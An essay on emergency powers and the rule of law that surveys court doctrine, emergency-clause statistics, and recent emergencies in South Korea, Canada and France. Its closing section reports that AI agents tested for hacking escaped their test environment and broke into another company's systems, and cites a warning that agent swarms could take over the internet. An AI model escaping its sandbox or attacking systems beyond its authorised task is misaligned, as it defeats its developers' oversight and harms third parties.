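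These examples do not show that damages suits make officials timid. The FBI misunderstood the rules on sharing intelligence, and surveys of American police have generally found that few officers think about lawsuits while working. If Mason's count of one lasting judgment in twenty years is roughly right, federal officials have more to fear from the time and expense of litigation than from losing. The CIA episode is better evidence that legal risk changes behaviour, but it interrupted brutal interrogation, the kind of act Gross wants officials to hesitate over.

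Schuck proposed that victims sue the government instead of the official. This fits Mason's view that most abuses come from an agency's training and culture, and it gives victims a defendant who can pay. It works less well when the illegal order comes from the top, because the people who gave it can pay the damages with public money.

Colorado adopted a compromise for its police in 2020. It abolished qualified immunity for claims under the state constitution and made employers pay almost all of any award. An officer who did not act on a good-faith and reasonable belief that his conduct was lawful must contribute 5 per cent of the award or $25,000, whichever is less. This would apply to an official who admitted to knowingly breaking the law. But the employer decides whether the officer met the standard, so in an emergency the superiors who told him to act could make that decision.

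## Courts during emergencies: legal black holes and grey holes

A suit for damages comes after the harm, so a person still in detention needs a judge who can order a release. In January 2002 the United States began taking prisoners to its naval base at Guantanamo Bay, where it believed no judge could do so. The base stands on land leased from Cuba, which keeps formal sovereignty, and the government argued that foreigners held there had no access to American courts.

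In 2002, English appeal judges called detention at Guantanamo Bay a "legal black hole", and a lecture by Johan Steyn, a judge of Britain's highest court, made the phrase famous a year later (*Guantanamo Bay*, 2003). The base then held about 660 prisoners. The US president had denied all of them prisoner-of-war status and planned trials in which the military would supply the interrogators, prosecutors, defence counsel, judges and executioners. No prisoner could ask a court whether the army had any reason to hold him. Steyn pointed out that holding prisoners offshore to avoid the courts was an old device. In 1667, the Earl of Clarendon's accusers in Parliament charged him with sending prisoners to "remote islands" to keep them from using habeas corpus, and Parliament outlawed the practice in 1679.

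### Why a little law may be worse than none

Dyzenhaus adopted Steyn's phrase "legal black hole" for situations in which the law does not constrain officials. He added the "grey hole", in which legal constraints exist but are so weak that the government can do almost as it pleases. A prisoner may get a hearing, for example, but no real chance to answer the case against him.

One of Dyzenhaus's examples is *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). The US military was holding Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, based on a short statement by a Pentagon official. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected the government's claim that this statement was enough to justify holding him. But the leading opinion, by four of them, would have let the government rely on hearsay, presume that its evidence was true until Hamdi rebutted it, and perhaps hold the hearing before a military tribunal.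 Only Justice Thomas would have left the detention to the president. Dyzenhaus writes that a little legality can be "more lethal to the rule of law than none", and he thinks Thomas's opinion did less damage because it left the government unable to claim that legal standards governed what it was doing.

Weak procedures can still help some prisoners whom a black hole would have kept. Nine days after *Hamdi*, the Pentagon set up military panels at Guantanamo, where detainees had no lawyer and could not see classified evidence. The panels ruled against 520 of 558 men but found that the other 38 should no longer count as enemy combatants. Hamdi himself never got his hearing, because the government sent him to Saudi Arabia that October on condition that he give up his citizenship. Dyzenhaus, however, is concerned with a slower harm, in which governments rely on the appearance of legality and later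 judges copy the reasoning.

### Liversidge, Sachs and Korematsu

During the Second World War, a British regulation let the home secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" was of hostile origin or associations. The government detained Robert Liversidge in 1940, and he sued for false imprisonment. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941) the House of Lords ruled against him by four to one. The majority held that in wartime the home secretary needed only to think he had reasonable cause, so no court could examine his grounds. Lord Atkin, dissenting, thought the words required real grounds, and he complained of judges who were "more executive minded than the executive". British courts later adopted his reading.

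By then the majority's reasoning had influenced a South African case. In 1963 police there detained Albie Sachs, an anti-apartheid lawyer, under a statute that let them hold people for interrogation for up to ninety days. Two judges ruled that he could have books, since Parliament could hardly have meant to punish an unconvicted man. In 1964 the country's highest court reversed them, following the approach in *Liversidge*. The statute did not mention conditions of detention, so the judges could have ruled either way. Dyzenhaus argues that the decision encouraged the security police to think they could torture detainees with impunity, while its careful legal reasons helped the government claim that it respected the rule of law. The case is good evidence for the slower harm he describes, although the government had also packed the court, which might have reached the same result without *Liversidge*.

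*Korematsu* followed a similar pattern. Justice Hugo Black wrote for a majority of six that racial restrictions called for "the most rigid scrutiny", but accepted the army's account of the danger. Justice Frank Murphy, one of the three dissenters, examined that account and found no reasonable basis for it. In 1984 a federal judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction because, as Steyn recounts, the government had knowingly withheld information about military necessity from the courts.

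On the day it decided *Korematsu*, the Court also ruled that the government could not detain Mitsuye Endo, a citizen it admitted was loyal, because Congress had not authorised it. Endo had filed her petition 29 months earlier, and the army had announced the day before the ruling that it was ending the exclusion. Cass Sunstein sees in the two decisions a sensible approach, in which judges avoid grand constitutional rulings in an emergency but insist that Congress clearly authorise any loss of liberty. Dyzenhaus replies that the majority in *Korematsu* did not insist on this, even though Justice Jackson's dissent had pointed out that the evacuation rested on a military order, not an act of Congress. The requirement does not protect people if judges accept vague authorisation.

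### Legality as the work of all three branches

The dissents matter to Dyzenhaus because they show that the majorities could have ruled differently under existing law. He distinguishes rule *by* law, which requires only that some statute permit what the government does, from the rule *of* law, which also requires officials to treat people according to principles that protect them from arbitrary power.

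All three branches share the duty to uphold those principles. Legislators should write emergency statutes whose use judges can supervise and, where ordinary courts cannot handle secret evidence, design bodies such as the Special Immigration Appeals Commission. Agencies should be able to justify each decision. Judges should assume that the legislature meant to respect the rule of law and make weak procedures effective where the text allows. If the text is too explicit to allow this, they should say publicly that they can no longer do their job.

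Dyzenhaus thinks Ackerman gave up too early on this kind of supervision by leaving detainees with little legal protection during the emergency itself. He also asks why judges who fail to stand up to the government over detention would do so over the escalator. But to enforce the escalator, judges only have to count votes. Dyzenhaus's own scheme depends on others being willing to cooperate, and he concedes that the law cannot rescue a country in which too few officials and citizens believe in it.

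Britain's detention of foreign terrorist suspects after September 11 was a fair test of his ideas. Parliament let the home secretary detain them indefinitely if he could not deport them because they might face torture abroad. He held several of them in Belmarsh prison in London. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission could review each detention, so this was at worst a grey hole. In December 2004 the House of Lords ruled against the government by eight to one. Seven of the eight judges in the majority accepted, some with doubts, that an emergency threatened the life of the nation. But they held that the detentions were disproportionate and discriminatory, because British citizens who posed a similar threat remained free. The court thus largely deferred to ministers and Parliament on whether there was an emergency, but reviewed how they had responded to it.

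The judges could declare the statute incompatible with human rights but could not strike it down. Dyzenhaus worried that such declarations let judges win praise for taking a stand while the law remains valid. In this case Parliament replaced the law within three months. The new control orders, which could impose curfews and electronic tags, applied to citizens and foreigners alike. In 2009, nearly eight years after indefinite detention was introduced, the Lords held that people under control orders must learn enough of the allegations to answer them. The decision followed a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights.

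### Vermeule and the case for deference

Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, thinks that such holes are unavoidable. His main example is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets the procedures for US federal agencies and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. He finds black holes in the activities the Act exempts, such as certain military functions, and in the courts' refusal to apply it to the president. These exemptions may matter more today. Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, observes that far more agencies deal with security threats now than when Congress passed the Act.

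The grey holes come from standards such as "arbitrary", "reasonable" and "good cause", which Vermeule calls adjustable parameters because judges can apply them strictly or loosely. Congress needs them because it regulates many different agencies and cannot foresee every crisis. He argues that judges loosen these standards in emergencies because they believe the executive knows more than they do, and that this gap is widest in an emergency. According to Criddle (2010), in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, Vermeule dismisses extending the rule of law to all administrative action as a "hopeless fantasy".

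Vermeule also predicted that lower courts would defer more after September 11. Epstein (2023), in *Administrative Law Consequentialism*, tested this on lawsuits over classified documents and found that the attacks had no statistically significant effect on how often judges sided with the government. The test measures only whether deference changed, and judges had rarely ordered the release of classified documents before 2001 either. The result therefore weakens Vermeule's claim about emergencies more than his claim about grey holes, which he thinks also exist in ordinary times. A commentator at Law & Liberty took a preliminary look at "good cause", which lets agencies issue rules without public consultation, and also found a pattern that conflicts with Vermeule's account.

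With Eric Posner of the University of Chicago, Vermeule moved from describing judicial deference to recommending it. *Terror in the Balance* (2007) argues that judges have less information than the executive, act more slowly, and have not been shown to balance security and liberty better. In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does. A president who needs the public's trust may limit himself, for example by appointing members of the other party. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Vermeule and Posner (2009) find a similar pattern after September 11 and in the financial crisis of 2008, when Congress delegated large powers but politics shaped the result. The House voted down the first bank rescue bill in September 2008 and passed a revised one four days later.

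David Cole replied in *No Reason to Believe* (2008) that the executive does not weigh security and liberty neutrally. Voters will blame a president for an attack but seldom for detaining innocent foreigners, so he has a standing reason to detain too many people. Politics, like ratification in Gross's model, does little for people without votes. Guantanamo affected almost no voters, whereas bank rescues affect most of them. Cole had also argued in 2003 that courts often do their best work between emergencies, when they set rules that constrain the government in the next one.

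Law and politics are hard to separate in practice. In June 2006 the Supreme Court held that a basic provision of the Geneva Conventions protected detainees in the conflict with al-Qaeda. Ten weeks later President Bush moved the last fourteen prisoners in the CIA's secret prisons to Guantanamo. There had been no election in between, but press reports about the prisons had already embarrassed the government.

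### Boumediene and what followed

The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that the habeas statute covered detainees at Guantanamo, and Congress twice changed the law to keep them out of court. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution itself gave them the right to habeas corpus. The government offered a limited appeal from the military panels as a substitute, but the Court found it inadequate. The Court did not decide whether the president had authority to hold these particular men, or how much proof he needed.

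Lower courts had to settle those questions. Lakhdar Boumediene, whom the United States had brought from Bosnia, won his case that November and went to France in May 2009, after more than seven years in custody. Researchers at Seton Hall's law school found that detainees won 59 per cent of the first 34 cases. In July 2010 an appeals court told trial judges they had been too sceptical of the government's evidence, and detainees won only one of the next twelve. Easier cases may have come first, but the timing suggests that judges loosened the standard, much as Vermeule would expect, while detainees kept the right to a hearing.

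### Alien enemies and troops in American cities

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". Presidents had used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. In March 2025 Trump invoked it against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that he said was acting with Venezuela's government. On 15 March officials used the Act to fly 137 men to a prison in El Salvador without hearings. Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn the planes around, but they continued to El Salvador. The government then said it could not get the men back because El Salvador was holding them. The men stayed there until July, when a prisoner exchange sent them to Venezuela.

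So a black hole existed again for four months. The Supreme Court closed it in April for people still in the United States by requiring notice and a chance to go to court. But such a hearing could become a grey hole if a judge may ask only whether a man belongs to the gang and must accept the president's claim that there is an invasion. In September, a panel of the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled two to one that judges can decide what "invasion" and "predatory incursion" mean. The panel accepted Trump's findings about the gang but held that they described neither. The dissenting judge thought the president's declaration was conclusive. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which set aside the panel's ruling, and heard argument in January 2026.

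Trump also sent troops into several cities that year, over the objections of state governors. He relied on a statute that lets the president call up the National Guard against an invasion or a rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. The government argued that courts could not review his decision, citing an 1827 ruling that the president alone decides when the militia is needed. In June an appeals court rejected that argument, but it reviewed the Los Angeles deployment so deferentially that he won.

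In October Judge Karin Immergut, a Trump appointee, applied that deferential test to Trump's deployment in Portland and ruled against him. On the night before he announced it, police saw eight to fifteen people outside the city's immigration building, mostly sitting in lawn chairs or walking around. She called his assessment "simply untethered to the facts". A panel of the appeals court disagreed, and the full court then threw out the panel's decision. Judges who see little danger can evidently apply an adjustable standard strictly. This fits Vermeule's description but not his prediction that review in an emergency will impose no real constraint.

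In December the Supreme Court took a different approach and refused, by six votes to three, to let Trump deploy the Guard in Illinois while the case continued. It said that "regular forces" probably means the professional military, so the president must first show that those soldiers could legally enforce federal law there. The government had not shown this. Eight days later Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

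| Decision | What the court reviewed | What it left to the president |
|---|---|---|
| *Trump v. J.G.G.*, Supreme Court, April 2025 | Whether detainees must get notice and a chance to challenge deportation | Whether there was an invasion, a question it did not reach |
| *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, Supreme Court, May 2025 | Whether 24 hours' notice is enough (it is not) | The same question, and deportation under other laws |
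| *W.M.M. v. Trump*, appeals panel, September 2025, later set aside | The meaning of "invasion" and "predatory incursion" | The facts about the gang |
| *Newsom v. Trump*, appeals court, June 2025 | Whether he had made an honest and plausible judgement about Los Angeles | Almost all the weighing of evidence |
| *Trump v. Illinois*, Supreme Court, December 2025 | The meaning of "regular forces" | Whether there was a rebellion, and any use of the Insurrection Act |

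The *W.M.M.* and Illinois rulings resemble the tariff decision, because the judges interpreted the statute without assessing the danger. This is Sunstein's cautious approach, and it worked better than Dyzenhaus would have expected, mainly because the judges required the president's authority to be in the statute's text. This approach can do little when Congress has made the president's judgement part of the legal test. The Insurrection Act, which Trump threatened to use in Minneapolis in January 2026, allows him to send in the army when he "considers" that obstruction or rebellion has made it impracticable to enforce federal law in the courts.

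### The hole each design risks

Accommodation tends to create grey holes. An emergency statute usually gives officials a power and the people affected some procedure, and the government can call the result lawful however little the procedure achieves. Drafters can reduce this risk by making the power depend on things a judge can check, such as a vote, a date or an attack by a foreign state. A power that depends only on what the president "considers" necessary increases the risk.

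Law can also create black holes. South Africa's ninety-day law barred every court from ordering a detainee's release, and Guantanamo's defenders relied on a legal argument about sovereignty. Dyzenhaus's *The Puzzle of Martial Law* describes martial law as an absence of law prescribed by law.

In principle, Gross's model avoids grey holes because the courts keep applying the ordinary rules in full. But when officials hold someone illegally, like the suspect in the shopping mall, she cannot use her rights while no judge knows where she is, and the officials need not explain themselves until the crisis is over. Dyzenhaus objects that if they can also count on an act of indemnity, the legislature has in effect created a black hole for them in advance.

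Judges might step outside the law too. *The Exceptional Role of Courts in the Constitutional Order* (Barber and Vermeule, 2016) argues that a judge must occasionally rule against the law to preserve the legal order. A judge who does this while claiming to apply the law creates another grey hole. Dyzenhaus wants judges to admit when they cannot uphold the rule of law, which is close to the candour Gross demands of officials.

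Either design could require officials to tell a judge within days whom they are holding and where. Ackerman's proposal includes a hearing for this, partly so that detainees do not disappear. Under Gross's model, an official who detained someone illegally could still obey this rule, but the judge would then order the prisoner's release. An official determined to keep the prisoner would therefore have a strong reason to break this rule too.

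## How emergency clauses have performed: cross-country data and test cases

An emergency clause is supposed to help a government protect people and to stop it from abusing its extra powers. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt have tested whether clauses do these two things, using data from most of the world's countries. They find that the wording of a clause affects what governments do, though often not as its drafters intended. Their data cannot show who stopped a particular abuse, so the recent emergencies in South Korea, Canada and France are more useful for that question.

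### Scoring the clauses

By 2013, 171 countries had an emergency clause, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. To compare the clauses, Bjørnskov and Voigt scored 351 past and present constitutions on six features. Three determine how easily a government can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must approve it and which grounds count. The other three determine whether the government can then dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, and censor the press or seize property without proper compensation. Each feature scores from 0 (tight limits) to 1 (no limits), and their index is the average of the six scores.

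Ghana's independence constitution of 1957 scored 0.14, because the executive could not declare an emergency alone and the grounds for declaring one were narrow. Its 1969 constitution, which let the head of government declare an emergency and suspend basic rights, scored 0.51. Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, so a reader cannot tell from the score whether a democracy or an autocracy will use the clause.

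The index gives all six features equal weight because no accepted theory ranks them. A power to dissolve parliament therefore counts no more than a power to censor newspapers, although Weimar's experience suggests that dissolution matters more. The index also leaves out powers that legislatures grant by ordinary statute, such as those in the US National Emergencies Act, Canada's Emergencies Act and the French law of 1955.

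### Declarations and repression

*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2018) found that countries without an emergency clause declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with one. This supports the view that governments will act in a crisis whether or not the constitution provides for it. But the finding is a simple comparison of averages, and the one in ten countries that lack a clause may differ from the rest in other ways.

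They also found that governments declared more emergencies over natural disasters when the clause made declaring one easy, but not more over political turmoil. This fits poorly with Rossiter's and Ackerman's rules, which they designed mainly for political crises and attacks. The finding doesn't test Ackerman's escalator, however, because the index does not score the majority needed for renewal.

*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020) studied 79 countries. More terrorist attacks made an emergency more likely, and governments that declared one generally became substantially more repressive. Governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, supposedly because they expected it to be unpopular. Ackerman had worried that they would use emergencies to win elections. A companion study, *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (2022), found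 that repression was more likely to increase after attacks in countries whose constitutions gave the government more discretion. Neither result proves that the legal powers caused the repression, since a government that already plans a crackdown has a reason to declare an emergency first.

### Deaths in natural disasters

Governments cannot cause earthquakes, so disasters offer a cleaner test. *Emergencies*, a study that uses the index, covers 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. Its 1,511 observations are country-years with at least one sizeable disaster. In simplified form, it estimates

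ln(*deaths*) = *a* + *b* ln(*people affected*) + *c* × *powers score* + other factors

The powers score averages the three features that measure what a government gains from an emergency. The other factors include population, income, type of government and the ease of declaring an emergency.

The study's estimate of *c* is 0.807, with a standard error of 0.296; it would be negative if extra powers saved lives. A country that scores one standard deviation (0.183) higher on the powers score can expect about 16 per cent more deaths from a comparable disaster, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 29 per cent. Most of the effect comes from the power to suspend rights. The overall ease of declaring an emergency had no clear effect.

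The study treats this as a causal effect and suggests that governments use disasters for other purposes. But the result was the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If suspending rights caused deaths, the extra deaths should appear mainly where a declaration had given governments the power to suspend them. Countries with sweeping clauses may also have weaker rescue services or worse buildings, and the model's other variables may not capture these differences. The model explains 79 per cent of the variation between countries but only 4 per cent of the variation within a country over time, so it relies heavily on comparing different countries. The results are only modest evidence that sweeping powers increase deaths, and no evidence that they save lives.

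*Emergencies* also concludes that sweeping powers harm human rights during serious disasters, but its estimates are too imprecise to support this. None of the index's reported effects on the paper's two human-rights measures is statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Unlawful emergencies

Some governments break the emergency clause. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, or 13 per cent, as unlawful. A declaration counted as unlawful if the government made it improperly, broke the constitution's rules during the emergency or kept the emergency going past the legal limit. Violations were more common in autocracies than in democracies. They were also more common in countries whose constitutions required a second chamber to approve the declaration, perhaps because a demanding procedure gives a government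 more rules to break.

The first pattern reversed during the pandemic. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) finds that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of them. Well-run democracies evidently break their own emergency rules too, at least when most voters can see the danger.

These studies come closest to measuring extralegal action, but they do not test Gross's model. They record constitutional violations but not whether the government admitted them or whether anyone ratified them. They would also miss an official who acts illegally without declaring an emergency, as Jefferson did when he bought munitions in 1807. The data cannot show whether officials behave better under emergency clauses or under Gross's model, in which they break the law openly and are judged afterward.

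### South Korea: six hours of martial law

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency. The president must lift martial law if a majority of all National Assembly members demand it, and can neither veto that vote nor dissolve the Assembly.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents held 192 of the 300 seats in parliament, declared martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. He had ordered troops to shut down parliament, according to CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction*. Crowds gathered outside, members climbed the fences, and staff blocked the doors with furniture while soldiers broke in through windows. At about 1 a.m., 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law, and none voted against. The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law at about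 4.30 a.m.

South Korea's clause gave members a definite task, which was to get 151 of them into one room to vote. But the constitution in force in 1980 had a similar rule, and it failed. That May, General Chun Doo-hwan's forces extended martial law to the whole country. The Assembly was due to meet three days later, but soldiers surrounded the building and kept the members out. Soldiers could probably have done the same in 2024. The Constitutional Court later said that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

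It also helped that Yoon's party did not control the Assembly. If it had, a vote against him would have needed support from far more of its members.

The Assembly needed 200 votes to impeach Yoon. The first vote failed on 7 December, when nearly all of his party stayed away, and the second passed a week later by 204 to 85. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from most prosecutions but not for insurrection, so prosecutors had been able to charge him in January, before his removal.

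On 19 February 2026, a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports that he still insists martial law was a lawful use of his powers. Prosecutors have asked the appeals court for the death penalty, and the court is due to rule on 26 January 2027. The Supreme Court has upheld a separate seven-year sentence for obstructing his arrest.

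In another case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024, before the declaration, to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court called the plan highly reprehensible but cut his sentence from 30 years to 23, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). A clause that requires a real danger may therefore tempt a president to create one. Ackerman's requirement of an actual attack has the same weakness, though his demand for mass civilian deaths would make it harder to exploit.

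Courts have also punished Yoon's ministers. Former prime minister Han Duck-soo received 15 years. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports that in October an appeals court upheld the former justice minister's conviction, reasoning that someone with his career must have known that martial law was unconstitutional. Gross's model depends on officials expecting this kind of punishment, which American officials now have little reason to fear. But South Korea imposed that punishment through its ordinary criminal law, on a president who never admitted acting illegally.

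### Canada: nine days and two court defeats

In 1970 the Canadian government used the War Measures Act to arrest nearly 500 people after separatists in Quebec kidnapped two officials. Parliament replaced that law in 1988 with the Emergencies Act, which sets a stricter test. The danger must be urgent and temporary, exceed what a province can handle, and be one that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. Parliament votes on each declaration, which lasts 30 days unless the government renews it, and an inquiry must follow.

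For about three weeks in early 2022, protesters against pandemic restrictions filled central Ottawa with trucks, and others blocked border crossings. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time on 14 February. The government banned some public assemblies and required banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Police cleared central Ottawa between 18 and 20 February. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency on 21 February by 185 votes to 151, and Trudeau ended it on 23 February, before the Senate had voted.

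It is hard to say how much the Act contributed to this quick end. The streets were already clear, so the government had little use for the powers. But Trudeau's minority government relied on the New Democrats, who had warned they would withdraw their support if he misused the powers. The approaching Senate vote may also have influenced him.

The inquiry and the courts disagreed about whether the government should have used the Act. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, though he said he reached that view reluctantly. Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada* notes that he also found problems in policing and in coordination between governments. The Federal Court ruled against the government on 23 January 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal did the same on 16 January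 2026. CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026) quotes the appeal judges' finding that the government "did not have reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed". Both courts also found violations of constitutional rights.

The evidence was mixed on whether ordinary law was enough. With the help of a court injunction, police had reopened the bridge at Windsor, the most important blocked crossing, the night before the government invoked the Act. In Ottawa, police had failed to act for weeks, and it was unclear whether they lacked legal powers or a workable plan.

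The government says the judges engaged in "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). But the appeal court said it had relied on the record available when the government made its decision. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the case, along with cross-appeals by two civil-liberties groups.

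The judges did not treat the Commons' vote to confirm the declaration as making the emergency lawful, and they still asked whether the government had met the statutory test. Parliament could have ended the lawsuits by passing an act of indemnity. The rulings came too late to help anyone whose account was frozen in 2022. If the Supreme Court upholds them, the next government to declare an emergency will have to show why the police cannot manage with existing law.

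Few of the emergency measures became permanent. In April 2022 the government made permanent a measure that applied anti-money-laundering rules to crowdfunding platforms, but its power to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order lapsed.

### France: six extensions and a new law

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande's government declared an emergency that night under the 1955 statute, which lets the cabinet do so for twelve days, after which only parliament can extend it. Parliament extended it six times. The last column shows the majority that Ackerman's escalator would have required for each vote.

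| Vote in the National Assembly | For | Against | Share in favour | Ackerman's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2015 | 551 | 6 | 98.9% | Simple majority |
| 16 February 2016 | 212 | 31 | 87.2% | 60% |
| 19 May 2016 | 46 | 20 | 69.7% | 70% |
| 20 July 2016 | 489 | 26 | 95.0% | 80% |
| 13 December 2016 | 288 | 32 | 90.0% | 80% |
| 6 July 2017 | 137 | 13 | 91.3% | 80% |

Under Ackerman's rule, the vote of May 2016 would have ended the emergency, although one more vote in favour would have kept it in force. But only 68 of the 577 deputies took part, including two who abstained, and the government would surely have brought more supporters if it had needed them. On 14 July Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and within a week parliament had extended the emergency for six months.

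The statute required deputies to vote repeatedly on whether to continue the emergency, and they voted to continue it each time. During the emergency, police carried out more than 4,000 searches without a judge's warrant. Officials also used the powers for purposes other than fighting terrorism. In late 2015 they confined 24 environmental activists to their homes during the Paris climate conference. France's highest administrative court allowed it, reasoning that the police were too busy with the terrorist threat to deal with violent protests as well.

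The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that made parts of it ordinary law. The National Assembly had backed the bill by 415 votes to 127 at its first reading. Under the new law, officials can close places of worship that promote terrorism, set up security zones and order a suspect to stay within his municipality. These powers are narrower than the emergency ones, since a suspect can leave home and officials need a judge's permission to search a house. Parliament set the main provisions to expire at the end of 2020, then extended them and made them permanent in July 2021.

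In France, legislators decided whether the emergency powers continued, and they mostly extended them. Most voters supported the policy, so neither protesters nor reluctant soldiers were going to stop it. *Permanent Emergency*, a law-journal essay, argues that emergency clauses specify clearly how an emergency starts but not how it should end. France had a different problem, because each extension had an end date and parliament kept setting a new one.

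### Whether emergency powers ratchet upward

In *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule doubt that emergency powers generally expand in a crisis and then fail to shrink. They argue that critics rarely explain why this should happen. If inertia keeps an emergency law in force, the same inertia should have made it hard to pass. They also point out that Americans had stronger civil liberties at the end of the twentieth century than before the First World War, despite two world wars and the Cold War. And if a measure lasts, legislators may have kept it because it proved useful.

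The argument about inertia is weak where declaring an emergency takes less effort than ending one, as under the US National Emergencies Act. It is stronger for France, where the emergency would have lapsed if parliament had done nothing.

The historical argument shows that liberty can recover after an emergency, but not that emergencies do no lasting harm. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy's yearly risk were 4 per cent in normal times, it would be 7 per cent during an emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 per cent, so the figure depends on how one estimates it. As that title suggests, another difficulty is that an emergency may be a symptom of a democracy already in trouble.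 South Korea would have fit that description if Yoon had succeeded.

South Korea's martial law lasted six hours and led to no new powers. Canada's emergency lasted nine days, and one financial rule remained afterward. France's lasted almost two years and led to a permanent law. Three cases are too few to show that longer emergencies lead to more lasting powers, and France also faced a longer threat, with new attacks during the emergency. But the two years also gave French police and officials time to make the powers part of their routine work, and in 2017 they could ask parliament to keep methods they were already using.

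Posner and Vermeule would reply that France may have kept those methods because they worked. Parliament dropped the harshest ones, including house arrest without charge and searches without a judge's permission, which suggests it learned something from experience. But the people who carried out the searches also supplied most of the evidence about their value, and much of the intelligence behind the searches was secret.

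## An AI emergency under each design

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI had prompted these agents to attack computer systems so it could measure how well they could do it. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agents ran on a GPT model and one that OpenAI had not yet released.

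After the breach, American politicians argued about whether AI was becoming a danger that calls for emergency powers. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Two days later President Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). Locke's warning about good princes would apply even if Trump used his discretion well.

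On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was already a national emergency and that he "would rather be safe than sorry", according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. Gioino (*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026) points out that only the president can declare one under the National Emergencies Act, so the speech had no legal effect. Sanders wants Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. His bill had been in a Senate committee since September.

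The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that Sanders risked crying wolf, because people might not listen when a real AI emergency came. Some of Sanders's evidence supports this complaint. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists disruptions to air travel, banking and email among the incidents he cited. Giella's (2026) *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* reports that two weeks earlier, the director of national intelligence had said November's outages were neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated foreign operation. But Sanders was asking for an ordinary statute, which both chambers would have to approve. Calling AI an emergency made his request sound more urgent but gave no one new powers.

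The worry in this dispute is also that the president will be too reluctant to use emergency powers, whereas the usual worry is that a president will be too eager. If the president does not want an emergency, Congress can start one only by passing a law over his veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities in the incoming Congress at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. That leaves them 11 senators and up to 31 representatives short of the votes needed to override a veto.

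### Powers officials already have

A president who wanted to act would find many relevant statutes, but Congress wrote none of them for an AI system that has escaped control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranked the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and IEEPA among the most promising laws the federal government could use, but concluded that strong oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

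| Power | What it allows | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The government can make companies fill its defence orders before other customers' | It no longer includes a power to requisition property |
| IEEPA (1977) | The president can block transactions and freeze property | The threat must come wholly or largely from abroad |
| Communications Act, section 606 | The president can close radio stations in a national emergency, and wire networks in a war or threat of war | It is doubtful that a data centre counts as either |
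| Export controls | The government can require a licence before foreigners obtain a technology | They do nothing about copies already running on other people's machines |
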